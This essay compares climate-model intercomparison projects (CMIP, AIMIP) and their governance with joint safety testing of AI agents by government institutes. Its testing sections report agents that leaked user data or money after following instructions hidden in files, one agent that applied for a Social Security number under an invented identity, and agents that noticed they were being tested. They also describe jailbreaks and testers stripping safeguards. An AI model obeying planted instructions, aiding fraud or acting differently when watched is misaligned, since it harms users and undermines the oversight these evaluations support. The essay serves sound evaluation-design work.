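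Both steps of this estimate are approximate. The excess may not shrink in a straight line, and CMIP7 raised the recommended length of the run from 150 to 300 years to make the estimate more robust. Doubling carbon dioxide also does not always produce half the response of quadrupling it, so CMIP7 includes an optional run with doubled carbon dioxide.

The atmosphere-only run, AMIP, helps modellers find the source of a model's errors. The modeller supplies the sea surface temperatures and sea ice observed from 1979 to 2021, and the model simulates the air above them. For example, many climate models make the Amazon too dry. In a full simulation, the error could come from the simulated ocean or atmosphere. If the Amazon is still too dry when the ocean temperatures are correct, the ocean component cannot be the whole explanation. AMIP began in 1989 as the first coordinated comparison of climate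 models, so analysts can also compare today's models with several earlier generations on the same experiment.

### What CMIP7 changed

In the previous phase, CMIP6, the organisers endorsed 22 community projects and combined their requests into one. Each project was optional, but centres came to see the combined list as a single enormous demand. Many also hurried to finish every simulation in time for the IPCC's sixth assessment, including those it did not need so urgently. The centres carried most of the burden, while the credit went largely to the scientists who analysed the output and published the papers.

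CMIP7 supplies projects with input data and technical standards and lets them set their own timetables, but it no longer endorses whole projects. The organisers picked a set of the projects' experiments, called the Assessment Fast Track, for the next IPCC reports. It includes six scenarios of future emissions, which another group of researchers designs, and simulations that separate the effects of greenhouse gases, aerosols and natural causes on past climate. The whole set is optional, but Dunne and colleagues advise centres to run the highest and lowest scenarios first, so that they still cover the full range if they run out of time.

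The Fast Track is short by CMIP's standards, but its three experiments that separate the causes of past climate change still require 516 simulated years each, or 1,548 per model. The DECK also grew slightly, because it now includes short runs on the energy balance that used to be voluntary. But centres now know which few experiments everyone needs and which they can postpone. Full-time staff help with the planning in a project office that the European Space Agency has hosted since 2022, according to CMIP (2025).

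An AI testing network could easily repeat CMIP6's mistake, because each institute has a risk it cares about most, and adding everyone's tests is easier than refusing some.

### AIMIP: the same method for AI climate models

Some AI models trained on past weather records can now simulate the atmosphere for decades at a time, with much less computing power than conventional models need. The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) is an attempt to compare them as CMIP compares conventional ones. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight models from six groups, including the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA and Google Research.

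The experiment is a version of AMIP. Each group trained its model only on data for 1979 to 2014 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The group then gave the model observed sea temperatures and ran five simulations of the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024. The last ten years served as the test, because they should not have been in the training data. Groups submitted their output using CMIP's naming rules, and anyone can download it. For comparison, Henn and colleagues included one conventional model, GFDL-CM4.

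Most of the AI models had smaller errors than GFDL-CM4 in simulating the average climate. The comparison favoured them because it measured errors against ERA5, which they had trained on and GFDL-CM4 had never been tuned to. The AI models also reproduced the atmosphere's response to El Niño well, but their day-to-day variations in most quantities were too small, typically by 2% to 10%.

The models differed much more on warming. Four of the seven models in the main comparison (NeuralGCM, DLESyM and two versions of ArchesWeather) captured the extra warmth of 2015 to 2024 fairly well. The other three (ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5) did so less accurately. Most models underestimated the trends in temperature and related quantities to some degree, even over the years in their training data.

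Henn and colleagues then warmed the whole ocean surface by 2°C and 4°C, which is far outside the training data. Nobody knows the exact right answer, but there are strong physical reasons to expect the air to warm too, and to warm more over land than over sea. NeuralGCM and DLESyM showed roughly this pattern. The ArchesWeather models warmed but lacked the extra warming over land. In ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5, the air over the ocean warmed too little and the land implausibly cooled.

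The three models that had trouble with the recent warming also failed worst in a much hotter world. With only seven models, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that testing models against past trends can give some warning of such failures. The size of a model's error in the average climate gave much less warning, since models with small errors could still respond implausibly to a warmer ocean.

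The protocol probably caused some of the trouble. AIMIP's organisers barred groups from using carbon dioxide as an input, because it rises so steadily that a model can work out the date from it and memorise when particular events happened. An earlier version of ACE2.1 that used carbon dioxide captured the warming trend, and Henn and colleagues think the ban explains the difference. In *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on AIMIP, propose two minimum requirements for AI in climate modelling. Drivers such as greenhouse gases must enter the model explicitly enough for researchers to vary them independently, and researchers must test the model outside the conditions it was trained on. AIMIP's first phase meets the second requirement, but the carbon dioxide ban rules out the first. The organisers hope to relax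 the ban once they have a way to prevent the memorising.

People who test chatbots would recognise two smaller problems. DLESyM's training data ran to June 2016, which includes a year and a half of the test decade. The organisers accepted the entry and disclosed the overlap. The protocol also didn't specify what sea surface temperature to enter over land. Some groups used a value that stayed the same when the ocean warmed, while others adjusted theirs. The groups therefore didn't run quite the same experiment, though this choice doesn't fully explain who failed.

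Brian Henn, who carried out the comparison, also trained one of the entries, ACE2.1. His dual role is less concerning than it would normally be because the data and evaluation code are public, and because ACE2.1 came out near the bottom on warming.

### The joint exercises of the AI institutes

AIMIP could copy CMIP closely because its entrants all simulate the same atmosphere. NAAIMES, the international network of government institutes, faces a different problem because its joint exercises have many institutes examine the same few systems, mainly to learn whether their methods agree.

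The network had published three joint exercises by November 2026, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). The latest came out in July 2025, 16 months earlier.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). It tested whether the safety rules of two openly available language models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, held up in ten languages, from English and French to Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a full English set of 699 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The institutes translated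 more than 6,000 prompts. Results in the other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, but stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English results.

The institutes released the third exercise, which tested agents, at a meeting in Vancouver on 17 July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore led one half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and banking software. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others the request was harmless, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger.

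The agent based on the larger model, Model A, behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, averaging about 46%. The agent based on Model B did so in 14% to 35%, averaging about 23%. Both did far worse than the chatbots in the second exercise, though the models and tasks were different. The languages are hard to rank because each agent attempted each task only once per language, and a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, assuming the tasks are a random sample of such tasks.

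The British institute led the other half, on hacking. The institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two more models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level security puzzles, and Intercode, a set of 79 puzzles that turned out to be much easier. Each model attempted every puzzle ten times.

### How far the results varied, and why

These exercises contain few direct comparisons between testers. In the second exercise, Japan and Australia repeated Singapore's tests in Japanese and Mandarin, with the same settings but slightly different computing set-ups. The executive summary doesn't give a figure for how much their results differed from Singapore's, but it recommends running each test several times to make results more reproducible. In the hacking tests, the three institutes ran a common baseline to align their set-ups, then each changed something different. So the exercises show more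 about which choices change a score than about how much two institutes' results differ when they make the same choices.

The results depended heavily on who scored them. In the fraud and leakage tests, two other AI models judged every attempt, and people then judged it separately. One judge model disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judge models were usually more lenient than the people, except in Mandarin, where both were stricter. When an agent began a criminal task and then stopped to ask a question, the human graders failed it for partly complying, but some judge models passed it because the crime was incomplete.

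Human graders also disagreed with one another, for example about whether it is safe for an agent to send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. The result of that task depended on what they decided. Testers have to settle such cases before they see any results, because better software won't resolve them.

Faults in the test environment were also common. In one Intercode task, the agent was told to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that the agent's virtual computer could not reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Some of those tasks could still be solved another way, so the faults do not explain every failure, but the scores probably understate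 what the models could do.

The effect of the settings depended on the model. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. When testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%, while Model F's hardly changed, probably because other settings already limited its randomness. In the fraud and leakage tests, South Korea found no significant effect of temperature on Model A. Testers therefore can't know in advance which settings they can safely leave unspecified.

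Extra computing effort and additional attempts helped less than the institutes had expected. More computing effort stopped helping at under a million tokens per attempt (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), though the limit was 2.5 million. Five attempts at each task reduced the uncertainty about as much as ten did. A common test can therefore save money by using a lower token limit and fewer attempts.

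### A minimum common test set

These exercises provide enough evidence to sketch a DECK for AI agents. Suppose several institutes want to know whether a new agent would help someone commit fraud. They could agree on three compulsory runs.

The control run would consist of 100 harmless office tasks. In the third exercise, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, often because they could not use the tools. An agent that cannot make an ordinary bank transfer will also fail to make a fraudulent one, and without a control run that failure could be mistaken for good behaviour.

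The second run would use 100 fraud tasks that resemble the control tasks as closely as possible, with the agent set up as customers receive it. The third would repeat them after the testers had done their best to remove the agent's safeguards, by retraining it or using carefully written prompts. This corresponds to the quadrupling of carbon dioxide. It is harsher than normal use, but it shows how much of the agent's good behaviour depends on safeguards that a determined criminal might remove. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) criticises Meta for testing whether its Llama 3 model complied with harmful requests without allowing for how cheaply users could remove its safeguards.

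The institutes would have to hold at least the following constant. The evidence in the last column comes from Seah and colleagues, except for the first entry, which describes a general risk with any system that runs on its developer's computers.

| What to fix | Example | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One dated release, with no updates during the tests | Two institutes unknowingly test different models |
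| Prompts | The full text of all instructions, with approved translations | Model E's success rate on Intercode fell from 67.5% to 62% when testers added reasoning instructions, though a fuller statistical analysis found no significant effect of prompts |
| Tools and environment | One packaged copy of the software, after a person has checked that every task is solvable | A wrong file name caused four of ten attempts at one task to fail |
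| Randomness | Temperature 0.7, with all related settings written down | Model E's average score fell by 39% at high temperature |
| Attempts and effort | Five attempts, with up to one million tokens each | About half of the Intercode tasks succeeded on some attempts and failed on others |
| Scoring | A written rule for each task, one judge model, and people to check a sample | Judge models disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks |

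They would also have to agree on how to turn attempts into a score. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent completes 20 of the 100 fraud tasks every time, never completes 40 of them, and has a 30% chance on each attempt at the remaining 40. One institute reports the share of attempts that succeed, which comes to

(20 × 1 + 40 × 0.3) ÷ 100 = 32%.

Another reports the share of tasks that the agent completes at least once in five attempts. The chance that it fails a 30% task five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so it completes about 83% of those tasks at least once:

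(20 × 1 + 40 × 0.83) ÷ 100 ≈ 53%.

Both figures are correct and could come from the same runs. The 32% applies to a criminal who gets one chance, and the 53% to one who can keep trying. A minister who saw only the two headlines would think the institutes disagreed.

Before testing the new agent, every institute should run the full set of tests on the same openly available model. If their results differ by more than chance would explain, they can look for the cause before the results matter. Paskov and colleagues also recommend recording the hardware, the software libraries and the random seed, a number that lets someone else reproduce the random choices. They recommend software that makes one institute's tests easy for another to run, such as the British institute's Inspect. Some differences will still remain, and how to combine results that differ is a separate question.

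A set of this size would leave out most of what each institute cares about, as the DECK does, but institutes could add optional tests on their own timetables.

### What CMIP never faced

Climate modellers adjust their models to match the past, and CMIP has always had to allow for that, but they have no observations of the climate of 2100 to match. An AI developer, however, can train a model on the exact questions a tester will ask, deliberately or by accident. Most of the tasks in the third joint exercise came from public collections, and the prompts from the second are in a public repository, so both are less useful for testing the next generation of models. Paskov and colleagues want evidence that test material has stayed out of a model's training, which only the developer can easily provide.

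If institutes keep their questions secret instead, outsiders have to trust the score. A reasonable compromise would be to use two equally difficult sets of questions, one public and one secret. Institutes would use the public set to check one another's methods and the secret set to score new systems, and would publish the secret questions after retiring them. A model that did much better on the public set would probably have been trained on it. This would be expensive, since someone has to keep writing new questions and checking that they are as hard as the old ones. And when a model runs only on its developer's computers, testers have to send the secret questions there, so they may stay secret for only one round unless the developer agrees not to keep them.

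CMIP publishes results under each model's name. The second joint exercise named its two models but did not reveal which results belonged to which model, and the report on the third identifies its models by letter. Anonymity may help governments and companies cooperate, and the exercises were meant to improve methods, not to rank products. But it prevents outsiders from repeating the test on the same system or finding out whether a later version is safer.

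The institutes don't have equal access. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only African member, graded answers in the second exercise and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third, but there is no record that it ran a model in either. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part doesn't in itself give an institute authority over the evaluation. If Kenyan officials doubted a result, they might have to ask Singapore or Britain to check it. Power in the network lies with those who run the models, whereas in CMIP running the models is a burden and the benefits go mostly to those who analyse the output. The network could come closer to CMIP by publishing complete records of what each agent did, which would let any member re-score the results without computers of its own. Repeating a test would still take computing power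 and the developer's permission.

The hardest problem is that some systems recognise when they are being tested, as happened in the third exercise. One agent was told to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number. It did so, but described the task as an exercise with a fictional character and warned that such simulations should be used responsibly. In the English tests, Model A showed signs of noticing the simulation at least twice and Model B at least five times. Seah and colleagues attribute much of this to unrealistic tools and recommend more realistic ones.

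More realistic tools would help, but they can't show that a system no longer recognises the test, since it might do so without saying so. Testers could instead vary the realism, giving the agent the same task in several versions, from an obvious simulation to a close copy of a real office, and comparing its behaviour. If it misbehaved more often in the more realistic versions, they would have good reason to think that the ordinary test score was too favourable. If its behaviour stayed the same, they would learn less, because it might have recognised every version as a test.

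## Looking after a model that many governments rely on

When governments use a model's output to plan sea walls and set banking rules, the people who maintain the model take on duties that most researchers never have. Someone must choose its inputs and assumptions, record which version produced which result, document its limits, let outsiders rerun and challenge it, pay for its upkeep, and retire it when it is no longer fit for use. In climate science, no single organisation does all this. Each modelling centre owns and maintains its own model, while CMIP looks after what the models have in common. Of these common elements, a small set of future emissions scenarios has caused the most trouble.

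### Who decides in CMIP

CMIP's Core Panel of up to eight scientists designs the experiments, and CMIP's infrastructure panel sets the standards for files and archives. Both panels answer to the Working Group on Coupled Modelling, a committee of the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which makes the final decisions. The project office at the European Space Agency supports both panels.

The choice of experiments for the Assessment Fast Track shows how these bodies work together. According to the *CMIP Annual Report 2023-2024* (Dingley, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2024), a task team drew up a list of candidate experiments in 2023. Modelling centres commented on the first version that December, and anyone could comment from February 2024. The Core Panel settled the list at a meeting in Hamburg in March, and the working group endorsed it the same week. CMIP also publishes a log of the proposals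 its panels have accepted and rejected.

Panel members are unpaid and serve for up to four years, with two possible extensions of two years each, according to CMIP (2025). They cannot order a modelling centre to run anything, because taking part is voluntary.

### Versions, limits, access and upkeep

Centres number their models, so analysts can tell the results of GFDL-CM4 from those of its predecessors. Input data have version numbers too. In April 2026, ScenarioMIP, the CMIP project that designs emission scenarios, released version 0.2 of its scenario data and named the team behind each scenario (ScenarioMIP, 2026).

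Documentation suffered in CMIP6 because the centres were overworked. Dingley and colleagues blame the long list of experiments, frequent changes to the data that CMIP requested, and late delivery of input data. The infrastructure panel now requires a minimum description of each model. CMIP has also planned software, the Rapid Evaluation Framework, to evaluate a model's output as soon as the centre publishes it.

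Outsiders can download that output and redo any analysis, but few can rerun the models. A centre that ran every Fast Track experiment would have to simulate at least 6,998 years. Dingley and colleagues estimate that the output from all centres will fill 5 to 10 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Critics therefore mostly challenge a climate model by comparing its output with observations and with the output of other models.

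Each centre pays for its own model and computing time, usually with public money from its own country, so no single budget cut can end the whole project. But the shared tasks depend heavily on volunteers, and a delay in those tasks affects every centre, as late input data did in CMIP6.

### How ScenarioMIP chooses emission scenarios

A climate model can't calculate how much coal people will burn in 2070, so modellers have to supply a scenario. ScenarioMIP began work on its latest set of scenarios with a workshop of 78 people in Reading, England, in June 2023. Its steering committee then wrote a proposal, sent it to an advisory group of about 80 people late that year, and opened it to comments from scientists and other users in May 2024. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) presents the final design, and the draft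 also went through public review at the journal that published it.

At this stage the scenarios were mostly descriptions in words, such as emissions "as high as plausible". Other researchers turned them into numbers with integrated assessment models, which calculate emissions from assumptions about population, the economy, technology and policy. For each scenario, one model run became the "marker" that all the climate modellers use. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) shows that the seven markers come from seven different models. This keeps any one team from dominating, but two scenarios may then differ partly because different teams produced them.

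Van Vuuren and colleagues state their assumptions openly. They call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is more than negligible, and admit that this is "a subjective judgment". They assume that climate change does no damage to the economy. This assumption matters most in the hottest scenarios, where the damage would be greatest. They give no probabilities, because the available methods depend on choices that researchers disagree about.

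ScenarioMIP used to give every climate model the same carbon dioxide concentrations, which concealed uncertainty about how much of the gas the land and oceans will absorb. In CMIP7, models that can calculate the absorption start from emissions instead. Their projections will reflect that uncertainty and may spread more widely as a result.

Leaving out probabilities is defensible too, but a city engineer who receives seven scenarios with no guidance on their likelihood still has to choose one, and may choose badly. This had already happened with an earlier scenario.

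### The dispute over RCP8.5

RCP8.5 is one of four pathways that researchers drew up for climate modellers in 2011. It describes a world with no climate policy, high population growth and a roughly fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate was that this world would be 4.3°C warmer by 2081–2100 than before industrialisation. The scenario's designers put it at roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then in the literature, according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*. It seemed less extreme at the time, because global coal use had grown by nearly 50% in a decade and cleaner energy was still expensive in most countries.

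Some researchers then described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", as if it were the likely result of doing nothing. A council that read a flood study based on RCP8.5 as a forecast might build for a sea level it had little reason to expect. It might also overestimate how much damage an ordinary climate policy would prevent, because the study compared the policy with an extreme case.

Critics of RCP8.5 objected mainly to its assumption that coal use would increase fivefold, which Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi called "exceptionally unlikely" in 2017. Actual emissions also stopped growing as fast as the scenario required, and for the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways.

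Detlef van Vuuren, who helped design the scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was always a "low-probability, high-risk scenario" and that calling it business as usual was incorrect. Other defenders point out that some dangers appear only at high levels of warming. Warming could also release more carbon from nature, so moderate human emissions would have a larger effect than expected.

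The critics seem right about how likely the scenario was and the designers about its purpose, but the designers' defence doesn't address the scenario's label. Chris Smith, who helped write the new scenarios, explains that researchers called such no-policy scenarios "reference" or "baseline" scenarios and used them as benchmarks for climate policies. Readers could easily take "baseline" to mean what would happen without the policy, but RCP8.5 was only one of many baselines and was near the top of the range.

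For CMIP7, Van Vuuren and colleagues judged it implausible that emissions would be as high as in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. They cited the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emission trends. They also stopped using no-policy baselines. The new High scenario assumes that governments roll back their existing policies. By Hausfather's calculation, it leads to about 3.3°C of warming in 2100, with half the carbon dioxide emissions of SSP5-8.5. The Medium scenario assumes that policies stay as they were in 2025 and reaches 2.9°C. CMIP warns that even with these lower emissions, warming could exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate proves more sensitive than expected.

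Smith credits the change to progress, saying that the world has "bent the curve" of emissions far enough to rule out RCP8.5. Hausfather estimates that progress accounts for only about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C difference between SSP5-8.5 and the warming expected under current policies. He attributes the rest to a baseline that was never particularly likely.

RCP8.5 had entered American politics well before its retirement. Project 2025, a conservative policy programme from 2023, called for the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using the scenario. In May 2025 a White House executive order listed its use by federal agencies as an example of misleading science. The order correctly stated that scientists had warned against presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome. But it also criticised agencies for using the scenario to study "higher" warming, the purpose its designers intended.

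On 16 May 2026, about six weeks after the new design appeared, President Trump wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its projections were wrong. He presumably meant the IPCC, which had made no such admission, and several news outlets repeated the mistake. The IPCC replied that it does not own the scenarios it assesses. Van Vuuren said its comments on the new scenarios had counted for no more than any other reviewer's.

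In *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), Gavin Schmidt, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, replied that every phase of CMIP has had new scenarios and called the political version of events "bad faith". The replacement was routine, as he says, but replacing a scenario does not remove it from the studies and plans that already use it. Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, argues that the misuse of RCP8.5 grew because nobody corrected it early. CMIP does not list correcting such misuse among its panel members' duties. It could at least publish a short statement with each scenario, listing the uses the scenario is unsuitable for and the conditions that would trigger a review, such as five years of flat coal use.

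### Has CMIP's influence outgrown its accountability?

Roger Pielke Jr, a political scientist and long-standing critic of RCP8.5, argues more broadly in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* (2026) that CMIP has gained enormous influence without the procedures that should go with it. Its projections feed into IPCC reports, national climate assessments, coastal planning and World Bank advice to more than 100 countries. A network of more than 140 central banks and financial supervisors also draws on them for its scenarios, which banks use to test whether they could withstand climate shocks.

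Pielke estimates that perhaps 200 people at about 15 institutions develop the emission scenarios. Sixteen of the 29 people credited with the CMIP7 scenario dataset work at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria or the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. A third of the 64 people who worked on the new design and dataset had co-written at least one founding paper of the earlier scenarios. Pielke alleges no wrongdoing. He compares CMIP with US federal advisory committees, which must publish a charter and generally meet in public, and with the European Food Safety Authority, whose experts declare their interests every year.

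Pielke lists seven things that an expert advisory body should have, from terms of reference to public comment, and says he could find no CMIP documents describing procedures for them. He is wrong on several points. CMIP (2024) published the terms of reference of its panel in September 2024, and those of the working group above it have been public since January 2025. He concedes in a footnote that the infrastructure panel has public terms too. CMIP has also published its procedure for choosing Core Panel members: an open call, a blind review of applications, a full review of the shortlist, and approval by the working group. In one round, more than 40 people applied for two places reserved for regions that the panel had never represented, and the two people chosen came from Benin and Mexico. Contrary to Pielke's claim, the public also had a say in the scenarios, through the consultation of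 May 2024 and the journal's open review.

Pielke has a stronger case about ScenarioMIP's steering committee, which makes the decisions that concern him most. The committee does not appear to have published terms of reference. CMIP's *ScenarioMIP call for members of scientific steering committee and advisory group* invited anyone to apply in 2023, especially people from the Global South, but the existing committee chose the new members. By Pielke's count, 9 of the committee's 21 members work in Europe and one works in Africa.

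CMIP also handles conflicts of interest less rigorously than the food safety authority does. WCRP uses the IPCC's definition of a conflict and says that potential conflicts "are subject to disclosure", but CMIP does not appear to publish any declarations. Van Vuuren co-chairs ScenarioMIP, and his institute, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, develops the model that produced the Medium scenario. That model may well have been the best choice, and its developers are obvious people to ask about scenarios. Outsiders could judge the choice more easily if CMIP published committee members' interests and the reasons for selecting each marker.

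Pielke's evidence about funding is less relevant. He shows that two philanthropies that campaign for climate action, ClimateWorks and Bloomberg Philanthropies, paid for work on the central banks' scenarios. Some of the same modellers worked on CMIP7, but that does not show that campaigners paid for its scenarios.

Two points support his case better. In a March 2025 report that Pielke quotes, CMIP's own panels asked for "more consistent and granular governance" and wanted to discuss a mandate for the "informal consortium" that produces datasets for the project. And while politicians argued about the new scenarios in the summer of 2026, ScenarioMIP restricted what people could publish from the data until 1 September. In July Pielke calculated that total emissions in the High scenario had fallen by about a fifth between an earlier version and the final one, so anyone who had quoted the earlier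 figure in May was already out of date.

CMIP's procedures make it accountable to climate scientists, which was enough when they were its main users, but not to a central bank or a coastal town. A US drug-approval panel advises one agency, which then has to make and defend a decision, whereas CMIP publishes scenarios that anyone can adopt. Users therefore bear some of the responsibility. Central banks could ask for published declarations of interest before they rely on a scenario. CMIP could address most of Pielke's valid complaints with little effort by publishing the steering committee's terms and letting the working group appoint its members.

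### The same duties for AI instruments

Scientists and public agencies have begun to rely on AI models to study the Earth. Microsoft's Aurora and Prithvi WxC, from NASA and IBM, were trained on records of past weather, and other groups can adapt them to new tasks at little expense through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Kelp, Arzani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science*, warn that people are adopting these models faster than scientists can evaluate them. They wrote in October 2026 to advise the US National Academies on priorities for Earth science from 2028 to 2037, and they want NASA to take a leading role.

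Kelp and colleagues mainly argue that an accurate forecast does not show that a model is physically reliable. Aurora, after fine-tuning on atmospheric chemistry, can forecast individual pollutants well up to five days ahead. In sunlight, nitrogen oxides and ozone react with one another at known rates, which constrains their relative amounts. Aurora's forecasts violate this constraint, even though the model had the data to learn it. Kelp and colleagues also describe how a model could predict ozone mainly from temperature, because the two tend to rise together. Such a model would score well until emissions changed. It could therefore fail when a government used it to decide whether to ban diesel cars, because the ban would change emissions.

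Documenting limits therefore requires more than publishing a score. Kelp and colleagues propose a shared reporting standard, under which developers would state, for example, how closely a model conserves mass and whether a change in emissions produces the expected change in a pollutant. Scientists can test that response by changing only one input. This works only if the model has that input, which was the problem with carbon dioxide in AIMIP. A model can also pass the test without representing the right process. Kelp and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually be able to check the process by examining the model's internal calculations, but such work has barely begun in Earth science. Agencies that need to choose a model now will have to rely on tests of its behaviour.

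The other duties also differ for AI. Choosing the inputs includes choosing the training data, and most developers use reanalyses such as ERA5, which tend to smooth out the extremes that matter most for disaster planning. Recording a version means keeping the model's weights together with a record of every step used to prepare its data. Kelp and colleagues treat this preparation as part of the model, because a user who enters data in the wrong units or on the wrong scale will get unreliable results.

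An AI climate model needs far less computing power than a conventional one, so outsiders could rerun it much more easily, but only if the developer releases the weights and training details. Kelp and colleagues call open models a precondition for independent checks. Maintaining an AI model also includes funding conventional models, because they can supply physically consistent training data.

Kelp and colleagues recommend open evaluation datasets, the reporting standard and a research programme on the safety of these models. None of these provides a way to retire a model. That will be harder than retiring an emission scenario, because withdrawing the original model does not remove the versions that other groups have already fine-tuned. NASA could keep a public register of the versions in official use, so that the agencies that depend on them learn of any fault found in the original.

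### One common model or several

CMIP uses many climate models but gives them all the same scenarios. Comparing the models may expose a fault in one of them. But when the scenario designers misjudged the top of the emissions range, CMIP had no rival set of scenarios that could expose the mistake, and it affected every model that ran the scenario. There is now some competition from outside CMIP. The association of integrated assessment modellers invites other teams to submit scenarios for the next IPCC report, and Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's physical science group, says that CMIP7's will be one set among many. But modelling centres can run only a few scenarios on their largest models, so CMIP7's seven official scenarios will keep a large advantage.

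A single model is cheaper than several. Governments that share one can put all their money into testing it, documenting it and training people to use it, and their officials will not waste time arguing over whose figures to use. Each extra conventional climate model adds thousands of simulated years to every round of experiments. The saving is smaller with AI instruments, because they cost little to run and much of the expense is in observations and tests that several models can share.

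Using several models protects against an error only if they don't all share it. Every model in AIMIP was trained on ERA5, so a flaw in ERA5 could appear in all of them, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among as many models trained on different data. A second model with different training data, or one based on physical equations, would be a better check than five more trained on the same data.

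Governments that rely on one model also depend on whoever controls it. The US export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed how suddenly access can end. In the climate model intercomparison project, one of the Core Panel's co-chairs works for the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency and the other for Britain's Met Office. If either government stopped paying for climate modelling, the project would lose experienced people and at least one good model, but the remaining centres could carry on.

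Open weights give some of the same protection, since a government can keep its own copy of the model. But a forecasting model also needs fresh observations every day. Kelp and colleagues warn of pressure on the public institutions that provide these observations and of a wider shift towards private Earth data. Two models from different countries could still fail together if both relied on the same satellites.

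A sensible compromise for most governments is to share the tests, data and archives but keep at least two models with different owners and different sources of error. For example, a group of small countries that issues flood warnings could run one AI model every day and use a conventional model to check every extreme forecast and a sample of ordinary days. That would cost much less than running both models all the time, and checking the ordinary days would help catch floods the AI model missed.

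## Interpreting disagreement among models

From 2001, when climate models disagreed, the IPCC roughly treated their average as the best estimate and the gap between the lowest and highest results as the range of possible outcomes. This worked well enough for a long time, but the IPCC had to change its method for its 2021 report because too many of the newest models simulated faster warming than other evidence supported. People who now want to combine several models of AI risk will face the same difficulty, with far less evidence to help them resolve it.

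### Why model spread is not a probability range

A pollster who interviews 1,000 randomly chosen voters can calculate a margin of error, but the CMIP models were not randomly chosen from all the models that scientists might have built. *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla et al., 2025) describes the collection as an "ensemble of opportunity", meaning that it consists of whatever models the participating institutions happened to have. At least 43 institutes have contributed more than 84 models. Some institutes have developed climate models for decades, while others run adapted versions of models developed elsewhere.

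The models also share components. Several American models and the Canadian, British and Norwegian ones all use the same scheme, McICA, to calculate how radiation passes through clouds. Many centres use the same ocean model, NEMO. A centre may also enter a coarse and a fine version of one model, and a simple average then counts that model twice. Researchers who have tried to count the independent models in CMIP find fewer of them than there are entries.

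Shared parts matter because averaging cancels only the errors that differ from model to model. Take 30 invented models that are each typically wrong by 1°C. If their errors are unrelated, the average will typically be wrong by 1/√30, or about 0.2°C. If half the variance of each model's error comes from something all 30 share, the typical error of the average is

√(0.5 + 0.5/30) ≈ 0.7°C.

When models share an error, adding another hundred of them would hardly reduce it. The error would not show up in the spread of their results either, because it shifts every result in the same direction.

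The spread among models can be much narrower than the real uncertainty. This happens, for example, when every model leaves out an important process, which is one of the reasons Brunner (2021) gives for not equating spread with uncertainty. Spread can also be too wide if models that disagree badly with observations stay in the ensemble. Katzenberger and colleagues think scientists can only partly tell whether the spread is too narrow or too wide.

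Ensembles are still useful. In many tests, their average matches the observed climate better than most single models do, because some of the models' errors are unrelated. Disagreement can also reveal a fault outside the models. In one case, forecasters noticed that some El Niño predictions differed from the rest and traced the problem to a previously unknown flaw in the reconstruction of past weather that those predictions relied on.

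### Scenarios, chance and model structure

The spread in a chart of future warming usually comes from three sources. Scenarios differ because nobody knows how much greenhouse gas people will emit. Natural variability makes even a single model give different results from run to run, since a tiny change in the starting conditions changes the timing of every later storm and El Niño. Models also differ in structure, for example in their formulas for clouds.

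Researchers measure each source of disagreement by holding the others constant. To measure natural variability, they run one model many times under one scenario. An IPCC chart shows 50 such runs of a Canadian model alongside the spread of 39 different models. To measure structural differences, they average many runs of each model under the same scenario, which mostly cancels out natural variability, and then compare the averages. When a model has only one run, they can fit a smooth curve to its results and treat the deviations from the curve as natural variability, but this shortcut has produced large errors for some regions.

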